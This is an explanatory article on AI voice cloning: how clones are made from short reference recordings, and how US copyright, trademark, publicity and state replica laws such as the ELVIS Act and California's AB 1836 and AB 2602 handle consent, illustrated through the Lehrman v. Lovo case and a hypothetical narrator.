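# Consent and Licensing for AI-Cloned Voices

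## How a voice is cloned and where permission can be asked

A voice clone is computer-generated speech or singing that sounds like a particular person. To make one, someone gives a cloning system a sample of the person's speech, known as the reference recording, and types the words the clone should speak. Engineers have worked on artificial speech for more than fifty years, but for most of that time adding a new voice took a lot of work. Early systems joined recorded fragments of a single speaker, so each new voice required a new database. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) credits neural networks with making new voices easier to create. Google's WaveNet showed in 2016 that a network could generate lifelike sound waves directly, and by 2023 VALL-E, a Microsoft research system, could imitate a speaker it had not been trained on from a few seconds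 of audio. Several companies now sell systems that can do this.

A voice identifies a person, and actors and narrators earn a living from theirs. Cheap cloning therefore raises the question of who must agree, to what, and when. Lawmakers, actors' unions and technology companies have answered differently, partly because they step in at different points in the process.

### From a recording to new speech

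Cloning usually starts with a measurement. A program called a speaker encoder converts the reference recording into a list of numbers, the speaker embedding, which describes the voice and ideally ignores the words. Researchers train these encoders to decide whether two recordings come from the same person. After training, two recordings of one person yield similar lists, and recordings of two different people yield dissimilar ones. The usual measure of likeness between embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

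similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

It reaches 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction. Researchers also grade clones this way, comparing the generated speech with a real recording of the speaker.

Another network, the acoustic model, takes the embedding and the text and predicts the sound in compressed form. A decoder then turns that prediction into a sound wave. The acoustic model has already learned how sentences generally sound from thousands or millions of hours of other people's speech. The embedding only has to steer it toward one voice, so a few seconds of recorded speech can be enough.

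Some systems, such as VALL-E, instead place the reference recording and its transcript ahead of the new text, so that the model carries on in the same voice. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a speech model from the Chinese company Alibaba that offers both methods, and recommends using the recording with its transcript to keep more of the speaker's rhythm and intonation. This method can also cause audible errors. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes a Turkish system for telephone assistants and narration whose users complained of missing words and silent gaps. The developers stopped continuing the recording, used it only to set the voice, and added automatic checks on each chunk of speech. Skipped words fell from 21.9% to 1.7% over 200 test streams.

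Both routes produce new audio, which need not contain any part of the reference recording. ElevenLabs's guide *Voice cloning* describes a clone as a representation of a voice that can produce sentences the speaker never said. However, *HeyGen Voice* (HeyGen Research, 2026) points out that most systems copy the sound of the microphone and room along with the speaker's voice, so a clone made from a phone recording still sounds like a phone recording.

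The clone a customer keeps can be very small. Google Cloud's *Chirp 3* service returns it as a string of text, which the customer stores and can use on several devices at once. Deleting the recording does not affect that string. Saygili and colleagues delete a customer's uploads seven days after training a voice from them, but the trained voice stays in service. A speaker who wants to withdraw consent therefore needs a promise that covers the clone as well as the recording.

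### Short samples, fine-tuning and voice conversion

Cloning from a short sample leaves the model unchanged, whereas in fine-tuning the developer continues the model's training on one person's recordings until its internal settings fit that person's voice. The survey *Voice Cloning* (2025) proposes "few-shot" for cloning with fine-tuning and "zero-shot" for cloning without it, but companies do not follow this usage. ElevenLabs, for example, calls its instant clones few-shot, although making one does not change the model. A contract that relies on either term should therefore define it.

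For a fine-tuned clone, ElevenLabs recommends about 30 minutes of clean audio, which it says gives steadier delivery and a better emotional range. Microsoft asks for 300 to 2,000 utterances, roughly half an hour to three hours of speech, and 20 to 40 hours of computing. Much less speech can be enough. Saygili and colleagues use one to five minutes of it to train a small add-on to their model, and the training takes about two minutes. Across four speakers, average similarity to real recordings was 0.77 with the add-on, up from 0.65 for instant clones. Their identity check counts two recordings as the same person at a threshold of 0.45. Four speakers is a small sample, though, and they have not yet run a listening test with many listeners.

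Fine-tuning can make cloned speech somewhat less clear. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Prompt Zero-Shot TTS*, fine-tuned Qwen3-TTS separately for each of 37 speakers. Timing and intonation became closer to the real speaker's, but a speech recogniser got 1.93% of English words wrong, up from 1.32%.

Voice conversion starts from speech instead of text. One person performs a line, and the software separates the words and pitch from the sound of that person's voice. It then rebuilds the line around another person's embedding. The target speaker's sample can again be very short. *Rhythm Controllable and Efficient Zero-Shot Voice Conversion via Shortcut Flow Matching* (2025) reports that clips of under two seconds gave a closer match than most competing systems achieved. Both people may have something to consent to, since listeners hear one person's voice and the other's performance.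 Some software converts voices live during a call.

### How much audio current systems need

In 2023, VALL-E's ability to clone a voice from a few seconds of speech was new. In January 2026, Hu and colleagues released a model that needs three seconds and that anyone can download for free. Commercial providers tend to ask for more, because the shortest sample that works seldom gives the best result. Alibaba Cloud asks for 10 to 20 seconds in its *Qwen voice cloning API reference*. The table lists limits from the developers above and from OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026), all for cloning without fine-tuning.

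| Developer | Length of the reference recording |
|---|---|
| Google Cloud | up to 10 seconds |
| Alibaba Cloud | 10–20 seconds |
| Saygili and colleagues | 3–30 seconds (20–30 recommended) |
| Microsoft, MAI-Voice-2 | 5–60 seconds |
| OpenAI | 10–60 seconds |
| Microsoft, personal voice | 5–90 seconds |
| ElevenLabs | at least 10 seconds (1–2 minutes recommended) |
| xAI | up to 120 seconds |

Nobody on this list needs more than about two minutes of audio. A voicemail greeting or a clip from a wedding video would often be enough, so keeping one's voice private is a weak defence.

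Where extra audio stops helping depends on the system. In *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), listeners' ratings of similarity rose from 3.87 with a two-second sample to 4.02 with six seconds, and eight seconds added almost nothing. In *RSE-TTS* (2026), scores for 30 speakers rose more steeply, from 0.378 at three seconds to 0.569 at 24, and had not levelled off. Even the shorter samples benefited from longer audio, because one part of the speaker description always came from the full 24 seconds. Saygili and colleagues found the best results at 20 to 30 seconds, after which their system broke down, with a character error rate of 47% at 60 seconds. The papers use different measures, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared.

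These figures mostly concern timbre, the colour of a voice. Capturing a person's manner of speaking takes a longer recording. Chen and colleagues gave one system between 30 seconds and 30 minutes of audio from each speaker, without fine-tuning it. Speaking rate, emphasis and intonation generally came closest to the real person's at around ten minutes, while the match in timbre barely changed with the amount of audio. This matters to professional performers because manner is a large part of what an audiobook publisher pays for.

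Clean sound also matters. Saygili and colleagues report that background noise only 12 decibels quieter than the speech made the Turkish system skip between 29% and 49% of words. Audiobooks, which anyone can buy, are close to ideal material because they contain hours of one person reading in a quiet booth.

The best voice-cloning products now perform similarly. In a blind test that HeyGen Research ran on its own platform, users cloning their own voices chose its model over ElevenLabs v4 in 62% of votes and over Cartesia's Sonic 3.6 in 54%. The test did not measure how well the clones would fool a friend, but in an earlier study by Barrington and colleagues, which Sun and colleagues cite, listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time.

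### Training, cloning and publishing

Suppose a narrator named Nora Feld records a novel for a publisher. A company could then train a general model on the recording, someone could use it to clone her voice, and someone could publish speech generated with that clone. These steps may happen years apart and involve people who never meet. Each may require her permission, and permission for one does not cover the others.

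The first stage is training, for which Hu and colleagues used more than five million hours of speech. Nora's eleven hours would make up about one part in 450,000 of that. Asking every speaker for permission is hardly practical at that scale, so a developer may rely on licences for the recordings instead. For their Turkish system, Saygili and colleagues took 1,772 hours of real speech, which software sorted into 19,969 speakers, from YouTube videos under Creative Commons licences. Whoever uploads a video grants that licence, and they may not be the person speaking. Ninety percent of the system's training audio is synthetic speech from a larger model, VoxCPM2. People whose speech was used to train VoxCPM2 therefore also influenced the Turkish system, though its makers may never have handled their recordings.

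Now somebody takes 20 seconds from chapter one and clones Nora's voice. It makes no difference whether her audiobook was in the training data, because these systems can imitate speakers who weren't in it. Chen and colleagues trained their encoder on data that included none of their 37 test speakers, and still imitated them. Even a strong right to refuse training would therefore not protect Nora from this kind of cloning.

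Permission is also easiest to ask for when a voice is cloned, since cloning involves one identifiable person and one file. OpenAI requires the speaker to read out a fixed sentence that allows the company "to create a synthetic voice model". Microsoft has the speaker acknowledge that a named company will "create and use a synthetic version of my voice". For instant clones, Saygili and colleagues accept the customer's statement that the speaker has agreed. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, there may be no company in a position to ask the speaker.

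Permission can also be asked when cloned speech is published. Suppose Nora agreed to the clone so that her publisher could correct misread lines in the novel. A year later, the publisher uses it to voice an advertisement for diet pills. Her consent to the clone was genuine, and nobody has trained a new model or made a new clone. OpenAI's sentence covers only making the model. Microsoft's also covers "use", which could include both the novel and the advertisement unless a contract narrows it. Neither sentence mentions scripts, duration or pay, which Nora would probably care about most.

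### Why most rules license cloning

Voice cloning has ordinary uses as well as fraudulent ones, which is a reason to set up a system of permissions rather than ban the software. Sun and colleagues list film dubbing and assistive communication among the applications of voice conversion, and Microsoft lists audiobooks and narration for visually impaired people among the purposes of MAI-Voice-2.

In dubbing, a clone lets audiences hear an actor's own voice in a language the actor does not speak. Microsoft says a personal voice made from one minute of speech can speak about 100 languages. Quality still varies between models. When Saygili and colleagues used English recordings to clone voices in Turkish, similarity was only 0.41 with a smaller model and 0.64 with a larger one. In audiobooks, Nora's publisher could use her clone to fix a mispronounced name without calling her back to the studio.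 She could also license the clone, for a fee, to read older titles she has no time to record.

Medical use is the strongest argument for voice cloning. Motor neurone disease can take away a person's speech, and recordings made beforehand let a communication device use that person's own voice instead of a stock one. If the illness progresses faster than expected, the family may have only a few voicemails. Only systems that can clone a voice from a short sample can help then, and those same systems make fraud easy. Consent checks can be unsuitable for these users, because someone who can no longer speak cannot read OpenAI's consent sentence aloud.

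Cloning software works the same way for a patient as for a swindler. The two uses differ in whether the speaker agreed and what happens to the speech afterwards. Most lawmakers and unions have therefore written rules about permission rather than banning cloning.

### Replicas, synthetic performers and soundalikes

Laws and union contracts use the term "digital replica" for a realistic computer-made version of an identifiable person's voice or appearance. Nora's clone reading a novel she never recorded is a digital replica, and a computer-generated film of her face would be one too.

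A synthetic performer is AI-generated and is not a replica of any particular person. OpenAI lets customers create a voice from a description, such as an adult with a warm tone and a mid-range pitch, without a reference recording or a consent recording. Saygili and colleagues made both of their original stock voices from descriptions. Nora can lose work to such a voice even if nobody has copied hers.

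A soundalike voice resembles a known person's but isn't made from that person's recordings. Advertisers have traditionally hired human impressionists after a star says no. Now a customer can also describe a voice and adjust the generated result until it could pass for Nora's. OpenAI tells customers not to request an imitation of a named person, but a customer can ask for a low, slightly hoarse, unhurried voice without naming anyone. OpenAI also warns that generated voices may not be unique. Whether the result legally counts as a replica of Nora's voice depends on whether the applicable rule is based on how the voice was made or on whose voice listeners think it is.

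## What older American law protects in a voice

American courts heard cases about soundalikes long before cloning software existed, because advertisers hired human imitators. Congress has never given people a general right in their own voices, so performers have relied on laws with other main purposes, such as copyright and trademark, and on the right of publicity, a state-law right to control the commercial use of one's identity. Several states have since passed statutes specifically about digital replicas, but Judge Oetken (2025) relied almost entirely on the older law when he ruled on two actors' cloned voices in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.*

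### Midler, Waits and the hired imitator

In 1985 Young & Rubicam, an advertising agency working for Ford, planned a series of car commercials around hit songs of the 1970s. It tried to hire the original singers, failed in ten cases, and used soundalikes for those songs. Bette Midler's manager turned the agency down. The agency then told Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years, to imitate Midler's record of "Do You Want To Dance" as closely as possible. Friends of Hedwig's thought they were hearing Midler. The agency had a licence for the song, and the commercial used neither Midler's name nor her picture. The trial judge compared the defendants to "the average thief" but knew of no law against imitating a voice, and ruled for them.

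The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), Judge Noonan agreed that the two most obvious laws did not help Midler. Copyright does not cover a voice, because a voice is not a fixed work. California's publicity statute does cover a person's "voice", but the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. California also has an older, judge-made right in one's identity. The Ninth Circuit had applied it in 1974 to a cigarette advertisement that showed a racing driver's car, with its number changed and the driver's features hidden. Noonan reasoned that a voice is more personal than a car. He also asked why the agency had tried to hire Midler, and then paid someone to imitate her, if her voice had no value to it.

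The holding covers only cases where someone deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive, widely known voice to sell a product, and Noonan expressly declined to go further. Deliberate imitation was easy to show because, as the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported, company officials conceded at trial that Hedwig had instructions to imitate Midler. The jury awarded Midler $400,000.

Tom Waits won a larger sum in *Waits v. Frito-Lay*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 1992. Waits has a gravelly voice and refused on principle to do commercials. Frito-Lay's agency hired Stephen Carter, a musician who had perfected an imitation of Waits, for a Doritos radio advertisement. The jury awarded Waits about $2.5 million, including $2 million in punitive damages, and the appeals court upheld nearly all of it. Waits also won under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, because listeners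 could think he had endorsed the product. The appeals court also upheld the trial judge's refusal to instruct the jury that a singer must be known beyond his own fans for his voice to be protected.

An advertiser with cloning software no longer needs to hire an imitator like Hedwig or Carter. That should make little difference to someone like Midler, because Noonan's reasoning concerned whose identity the advertiser exploited rather than the method of imitation. The change matters more to the narrator Nora Feld. Her listeners might recognise her, but she is not a singer, and a court might not find her widely known. Selling her clone as a narrator also differs considerably from using a star's voice to sell cars. Newer disputes are testing the law's limits. Coats (2026), in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*, reports that a California judge let the radio host David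 Greene's suit over a Google AI voice proceed.

### Why copyright allows an imitation

Nora's audiobook contains a text, a recording and a voice. The author normally owns the copyright in the text, and the publisher may well own the copyright in the recording, but nobody owns a copyright in the voice.

Section 114(b) of the US Copyright Act gives the owner of a sound recording control over copies that "directly or indirectly recapture the actual sounds fixed in the recording", and over remixes of those sounds. The owner has no control over a separate recording made entirely of other sounds, even if they imitate the original. A tribute singer with a licence for the song can therefore imitate a famous recording in every detail without infringing the copyright in that recording.

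Cloned speech usually counts as permitted imitation, because a cloning system generates new audio. Someone who uploads Nora's audiobook to a pirate site copies the actual sounds, while someone who clones her voice to read a different book imitates them. A copy in a different file format is still a copy, and Oetken cited an earlier ruling that said this about converting CDs to MP3 files. He did not decide what would happen if a clone regenerated an existing recording exactly.

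### How Lovo obtained two actors' voices

Lovo, a company based in Berkeley, California, sold subscriptions to a text-to-speech program called Genny. In October 2019 an anonymous user contacted the voice actor Linnea Sage on Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work. When Sage asked what the recordings were for, the user replied that they were test scripts for radio advertisements, for internal use only, and so would "not require rights of any sort". She delivered them for $400. In May 2020 another anonymous user asked Paul Lehrman for recordings, saying they were for internal, academic research only. Lehrman asked for a guarantee that the buyer would not use them for anything else, and got one. He delivered 104 recordings for $1,200.

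The actors say "tomlsg" was Lovo's co-founder Tom Lee, and Lovo's lawyers later identified the other user as an employee. In July 2023 the actors heard a podcast whose artificial narrator sounded exactly like Lehrman. They found that Lovo was selling a clone of his voice as "Kyle Snow" and one of hers as "Sally Coleman". When their lawyers complained, Lovo answered that it had permission, that sales of the two voices were negligible and that it had removed them. The actors dispute this, and their lawyers allege in Pollock Cohen's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Sixth Cause of Action* (2025) that Kyle Snow was Lovo's default voice from 2021 to September 2023 and that Lovo promoted it as its fourth-best.

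Lehrman and Sage sued Lovo in New York in May 2024, for themselves and a proposed class of other voice actors. Lovo moved to dismiss every claim. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would plausibly entitle the plaintiffs to relief. On 10 July 2025, Judge Oetken dismissed some claims and let others proceed, as follows.

| Claim | Result |
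|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Continues |
| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | Continues |
| New York consumer protection law | Continues |
| Copyright: playing Sage's own recording in promotional material | Continues |
| Copyright: training Genny on the recordings | Dismissed, with permission to amend |
| Copyright: speech generated with the clones | Dismissed |
| Trademark and false advertising (Lanham Act) | Dismissed |
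| Fraud, unjust enrichment, conversion, unfair competition | Dismissed |

The actors may now gather and present evidence on the claims that continue, but no court has found that Lovo deceived them. Most of the dismissals carry more weight, because those claims would fail legally even if the actors' account were true. Still, this is one trial judge's ruling, and judges elsewhere may disagree.

### Why trademark and copyright mostly failed

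A trademark identifies who is behind a product. Oetken rejected Lovo's arguments that a voice cannot do this and that the actors were not celebrities. The claim still failed because voice actors sell their voices as a service, so customers hear the voice as the product itself and not as a sign of who made it. He compared the case with one about a baseball calendar with photographs of Babe Ruth. The photographs were what the calendar's buyers wanted, and they did not indicate who had published it. By the same logic, the words "read by Nora Feld" on a cover might work as a trademark, but eleven hours of her reading would not.

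Oddly, this meant that Waits could use trademark law against a snack commercial, while people who earn their whole living from their voices could not use it against a company selling copies of those voices. But Oetken had a practical reason. Trademark infringement requires no bad intent, so on the actors' theory Sage could sue a newcomer who happened to sound like her. People can also sell trademark rights. Oetken cites a case in which the Cousteau Society, holding rights that Jacques Cousteau had assigned to it, successfully sued his granddaughter for using his name and likeness in her business.

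The copyright claims succeeded only in part. Lovo had played part of Sage's real recording beside her clone in a pitch to investors, and later posted the presentation on YouTube. The claim over that recording continues because Lovo reproduced the actual sounds. The claim over the clones' speech failed because the actors did not allege that Genny had reproduced any of their recordings. Oetken read it as a claim to copyright in their voices themselves, which section 114(b) rules out however good the imitation is.

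### New York's right against commercial use

The strongest surviving claim rests on sections 50 and 51 of the New York Civil Rights Law. Section 50 forbids using a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent, and section 51 lets that person sue. The person doesn't have to be famous under either section, so they are far more useful than the *Midler* rule to someone like Nora.

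Lovo's main objection was that New York had amended its law to cover digital replicas of dead people, which implied that the legislature had left living people's replicas outside section 50. Oetken disagreed. New York's highest court had already said in 2018, in a suit by the actress Lindsay Lohan over a video game, that a computer-generated image can count as a person's "portrait", so he reasoned that the legislature had no need to add living people. He saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly than "portrait". He also refused to let Lovo avoid liability by giving the clones invented names, because allowing that would create an enormous loophole.

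The California statute also contains the word "voice", but Noonan read it to mean that Hedwig's imitation was Hedwig's own voice, whereas Oetken found that Kyle Snow was plausibly Lehrman's. The two rulings can be reconciled, because Lovo built Kyle Snow from Lehrman's recordings while Hedwig did the singing herself. But on that reading, the statutes would not cover soundalikes made without the person's recordings. Oetken did not have to decide such a case, although his emphasis on whether people recognise the voice would help someone who brought one.

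The New York right covers uses in advertising and trade, but not newsworthy uses or matters of public interest. A person must also sue within one year. The year normally runs from first publication, and courts have been unwilling to start it later for someone who did not know about the use. If Nora's publisher ran the diet-pill advertisement once and she heard it 14 months later, she would probably be too late. Lehrman and Sage avoided this problem, at least for now, because each new clip from a clone may count as a new publication. Copyright owners have three years to sue, and in New York's federal courts that period starts when the owner discovers the infringement or should have discovered it.

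### Promises made in a chat window

The contract claim depends on a few lines of online chat. Under Fiverr's standard terms, someone who buys a voice-over may use it forever and for any purpose except commercials and radio, television or internet spots. Broader rights cost extra, and Lovo conceded that it had not bought them. Lovo argued that this licence let it train Genny on the recordings, and "any purpose" could be read that way. The actors had a good answer only because they had asked questions before delivering the recordings. Oetken found it plausible that the assurances they received replaced the standard terms with narrower ones.

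Lovo also argued that the messages could not form a binding contract, because New York requires a signed writing for agreements that cannot be completed within a year. Oetken accepted chat messages as writing and screen names as signatures. An actor who asks in writing what a recording is for, and keeps the answer, may therefore be able to enforce a limit on its use. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so it would not help Nora against a stranger who bought her audiobook and cloned her voice from it.

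The actors could not base a fraud claim on the same broken promises. New York law treats a promise that someone never meant to keep as a breach of contract, and it limits fraud damages to money the victim actually lost, which excludes income from future work that a clone might take from an actor.

The consumer protection claim concerned Lovo's promise that paying subscribers would have full commercial rights in whatever they generated. If section 50 covers the clones, that promise was false, and a subscriber who used the Kyle Snow voice in an advertisement could, like Lovo, be liable to Lehrman. The actors could sue even though they were not customers, because New York lets a business sue when a competitor's deception diverts its trade. Subscribers to a cloning service therefore have reason to check whether a promise of "commercial rights" matches what the person whose voice was cloned consented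 to.

### The training claim and Lovo's bankruptcy

Oetken had dismissed the training claim because the actors never explained what training involves. They filed a new version on 31 July 2025. As Pollock Cohen describe it, Lovo converted the recordings into spectrograms, which chart how the energy at each pitch changes over time, and trained Genny on them. Lovo also built a separate neural network for each actor's voice. The lawyers allege that this duplicated the recordings hundreds of thousands or even millions of times, and that Lovo had to process the originals again for each update to the voices.

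Lovo's lawyers reply in their *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that a spectrogram is a chart and contains no "actual sounds", so making one cannot infringe a sound recording. They add that the actors based their account of training on two blog posts, neither of which describes Lovo's system. The actors compare a spectrogram to a digital copy of an analogue recording. That analogy is imperfect because people make MP3 files to play the same recording back, which is not the purpose of a training spectrogram. The chart analogy is also imperfect because software can rebuild recognisable speech from a spectrogram, which makes it much closer to a copy than an ordinary chart is. Section 114(b) also covers copies that recapture the sounds "indirectly", which may favour the actors.

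Lovo's other defence was fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying, especially for a new purpose that does not replace the original in its market. Lovo's lawyers point out that the actors say they made the recordings only for academic or internal use. The lawyers conclude that the recordings had no market to harm and that commercial AI training was a new purpose. Lovo would thus benefit from the assurances it is accused of breaking. The actors answer that the recordings and the clones have the same purpose, producing commercial voice-overs, and that the clones compete directly with them.

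A hearing on these arguments was due on 16 June 2026, but Lovo filed for liquidation under Chapter 7 of the US Bankruptcy Code on 27 May, according to its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026). Such a filing automatically halts lawsuits against the company, and Oetken stayed the case the next day. The stay leaves the training question undecided in this case, but a court may decide it in another. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reports on similar suits by book narrators and others.

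Even a clear win would now bring the actors little money. Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026). The liabilities presumably include little or nothing for the actors' claims. Lovo advertised that it had used thousands of voices. If a thousand people had valid claims, the listed assets would come to $245 each, before the costs of liquidation. They may get nothing, because the case is listed as having no assets to distribute, according to Miami Herald's *AI voice cloning firm Lovo Inc. collapses in Chapter 7 bankruptcy*.

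The bankruptcy filing also bars outsiders from taking control of Lovo's property, which may include its trained models. An actor who wants a clone deleted would probably have to ask the bankruptcy court first, and a trustee looking for money to pay creditors might prefer to sell the software. The filing doesn't protect Lovo's subscribers, so actors could still sue a business that used their clones. But they would first have to find that business, and the one-year limit would apply to each use.

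### A settlement and some trademark filings

Another early suit also ended without a decision on the main questions. In August 2024 the audiobook narrators Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett, together with authors and a publisher, sued ElevenLabs in federal court in Delaware. They alleged that the company had used their audiobooks to make two of its stock voices, "Bella" and "Adam". They relied on rights in their voices and likenesses, and also accused ElevenLabs of breaking the digital locks on the audiobooks, which federal law forbids separately from copying. The digital-lock claim concerns how a company got the audio, so section 114(b)'s permission to imitate would not be a defense to it. The parties settled, which may suit narrators who want a quick result but gives Nora no precedent to use.

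Some performers have turned to trademark registration instead. By January 2026 the US Patent and Trademark Office had approved eight applications from the actor Matthew McConaughey, including one for the sound of him saying "Alright, alright, alright", his line from *Dazed and Confused*. A registration applies nationwide and makes it easier to sue in federal court. It may also make a platform or advertiser take a complaint more seriously.

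It is doubtful that the registration would stop a clone, and McConaughey's lawyers have admitted that they do not know what a court would decide. The registration covers one short phrase, while a clone can say anything else. To prove infringement, he would also normally have to show that the other side's use was likely to confuse people about who made or endorsed something. Werbin (2007), in *Can Distinctiveness of Musical Indentity be Protected under U.S. Law?*, accepts that a singer's voice can be distinctive enough to gain trademark significance. But he also discusses Astrud Gilberto, who sued Frito-Lay for using her 1964 recording of "The Girl from Ipanema" in a commercial. In 2001, an appeals court rejected her claim to a trademark in that performance. Babe Ruth's daughters also lost their suit over the calendar. They had already registered his name as a trademark for paper goods, but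 the registration did not give them rights over every photograph of him.

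## State laws that require consent for a digital replica

State legislatures have required consent for digital replicas in two ways. Some have made it unlawful to publish a replica without permission and let the person copied, or that person's heirs, sue. Others have made vague consent clauses unenforceable when the performer had no lawyer or union. Nora Feld would need the first kind of law to stop a stranger who cloned her audiobook, but the second may matter more in a dispute with her publisher.

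### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, took effect on 1 July 2024. It rewrote a 1984 statute that covered photographs and likenesses but not voices. The Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2091* (2024) gives every individual a property right in their voice, and defines a voice as a sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether real or simulated. Even Ula Hedwig's imitation of Bette Midler might qualify under this definition, and Latham & Watkins' *The ELVIS Act* warns that the act may apply to human soundalikes.

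Nora could sue anyone who knowingly used her voice in advertising or fundraising without her consent. She could also sue anyone who "publishes, performs, distributes, transmits, or otherwise makes available" her voice, knowing that she had not authorised it. This applies even if nobody is selling anything, according to the reference site Right of Publicity Roadmap, so a free song on a video site could be enough. Read literally, the provision even covers someone who posts a genuine recording of a neighbour against her wishes.

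The act also makes a person liable for distributing a tool if its "primary purpose or function" is to produce the voice or likeness of "a particular, identifiable individual" and the distributor knows that the individual has not authorised it. A general cloning service would probably not be covered, because it imitates whatever voice a customer uploads. But the only use of a model fine-tuned on Nora's recordings is to sound like Nora, so someone who posted it for download could be liable even if nobody had yet used it to generate speech.

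Exceptions cover news, criticism, satire, parody, fleeting uses, and portrayals of people as themselves in an audiovisual work. But they apply only "to the extent such use is protected by the First Amendment", so they may add little to what the Constitution already protects. The exception for portrayals also requires images, so the producer of an audio drama about a dead politician would have to rely on another exception.

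Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Redline Elvis Act* (2024), a marked-up copy of the full statute, shows that a successful plaintiff can recover actual losses and the defendant's profits. The law sets no minimum award, so Nora might get a free fan video removed but receive almost no money. A violation is also a misdemeanour. The right lasts for ten years after death, then continues until the heirs let two years pass without commercial use. Keeping a recording on sale counts as use, so a popular singer's estate could hold the right indefinitely.

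### Replicas of dead performers

California's AB 1836, enacted in September 2024, requires prior consent to use a digital replica of a dead person's voice in a film or sound recording. According to the text in AGORA's *California AB 1836* (2024), the requirement applies to anyone who "produces, distributes, or makes available" the replica. The person's voice, name or likeness must have had commercial value at death or because of the death. The right lasts 70 years. Rights holders can claim $10,000 or their actual damages, whichever is greater, but they cannot recover damages for anything that happened before they registered their claim with the state.

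Several relatives may need to consent. If Nora died without passing on the right by will or contract, her husband would hold half of it and her two children a quarter each. Consent must come from people who together hold more than half, so licensing a clone of her voice would require her husband and at least one child to agree.

In CCIA's *Joint Letter for CA AB 1836 Oppose* (2024), industry groups asked to limit liability to people who knew that the rights holders had not consented. The enacted replica provision does not require that knowledge, so a distributor who believed a studio's false assurance could still be liable.

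AB 1836 also has a drafting problem. The legislature left in an older sentence that limits liability to uses in products, merchandise, services or advertising, but under another part of the same section, films and musical works are generally not products. A defendant could therefore argue that the new rule covers almost nothing. A court would probably resist a reading that cancels the amendment, but the first heirs to sue may have to answer the argument.

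The New York State Senate's *S. 8391* (2025) strengthened the state's law. Previously, a producer could avoid liability for a dead performer's replica by stating in the credits and related advertisements that nobody had authorised it. The bill removed that option and extended the law to sound recordings. It also deleted an exclusion for recordings that merely imitate a voice, which was worded similarly to the imitation rule in federal copyright law. Unlike California, New York holds users liable only if they know that the performance is a replica and that the rights holder has not authorised it.

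The New York law protects people who lived in the state when they died and who regularly acted, sang, danced or played an instrument for a living. Nora's heirs would have to persuade a court that reading novels aloud counts as acting. Ochoa explains in *New York's New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect* that the right lasts 40 years but covers only people who died on or after 29 May 2021. S. 8391 does not mention this cut-off, so the law apparently still excludes a singer who died in 2016.

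Living Californians have no equivalent of AB 1836. California's *Civil Code section 3344* covers the knowing use of a voice in products or advertising, but Judge Noonan held in *Midler* that it did not cover an imitator's voice. A 2026 bill, SB 1111, would change that by adding digital replicas to the definition of a voice, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. An Assembly committee approved the bill 9–0 on 30 June and sent it to the appropriations committee, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*.

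### Contract clauses that courts will not enforce

California lawmakers dealt with living performers' contracts in AB 2602, now California's *Labor Code section 927*. It applies to any contract for "personal or professional services", so it covers a lecturer as well as an actor. A replica clause is unenforceable if all three of these conditions hold:

1. The clause allows a replica "in place of work the individual would otherwise have performed in person".
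2. The clause lacks "a reasonably specific description of the intended uses".
3. The performer had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with clear terms in a signed document, nor a union whose agreement expressly addresses replicas.

A producer can keep the clause enforceable by making sure that at least one of these conditions is not met. The clause therefore binds the actor if it is specific or if the actor's lawyer negotiated it. The law also sets no minimum pay. A clause that lets the producer generate a character's dialogue in every future season for no further payment is probably specific enough to be enforceable, even though it is a very bad deal for the actor.

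Even a vague clause signed without representation is still valid if the uses are consistent with the contract and with the "fundamental character" of the original recording. A stricter earlier draft required a clause to "clearly define and detail all of the proposed uses" unless the performer had representation, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The film studios' association opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it.

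New York and Illinois have similar laws. The New York State Senate's *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas* (2025) covers only replicas that a layperson could not readily tell from the real voice, which may exclude a recognisable but robotic clone. Its condition about lawyers also contains a stray "not". Read literally, the condition would keep a clause valid if its lawyer-negotiated terms were unclear and could void one if they were clear, which is presumably the opposite of what the legislature meant.

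Illinois's *Public Act 103-0830* took effect on 9 August 2024 and applies only to agreements made after that date. It originally had no exception for uses consistent with the contract. *Public Act 104-0282* added one from 1 January 2026, which brought Illinois law closer to California's and made it easier for producers to defend a vague clause.

### An actor who signed away "all uses"

Suppose Nora also plays a detective in an animated series made in California. She signed the contract in 2019 without a lawyer or a union, and it gives the producer her performance for "all uses in any medium now known or later devised". In 2026 the producer clones her voice from the old episodes and generates the detective's lines for a new season.

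Section 927 covers new replica performances recorded on or after 1 January 2025, so it applies to the new season even though Nora signed in 2019. The producer can still put the old episodes on a streaming service that didn't exist when she signed, because those episodes contain her real performance.

The first condition is met only if the clause allows a replica. The clause never mentions one, so Nora could argue that it covers only what she recorded. If she is right, section 927 doesn't apply, but the producer also has no permission to clone her. To rely on the clause, the producer must argue that it allows a clone, which helps Nora show that the condition is met. The clone must also replace work that she would otherwise have done in person. A clone used for the new season clearly would, but one used for a Turkish dub might not, because Nora doesn't speak Turkish and would never have recorded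 it.

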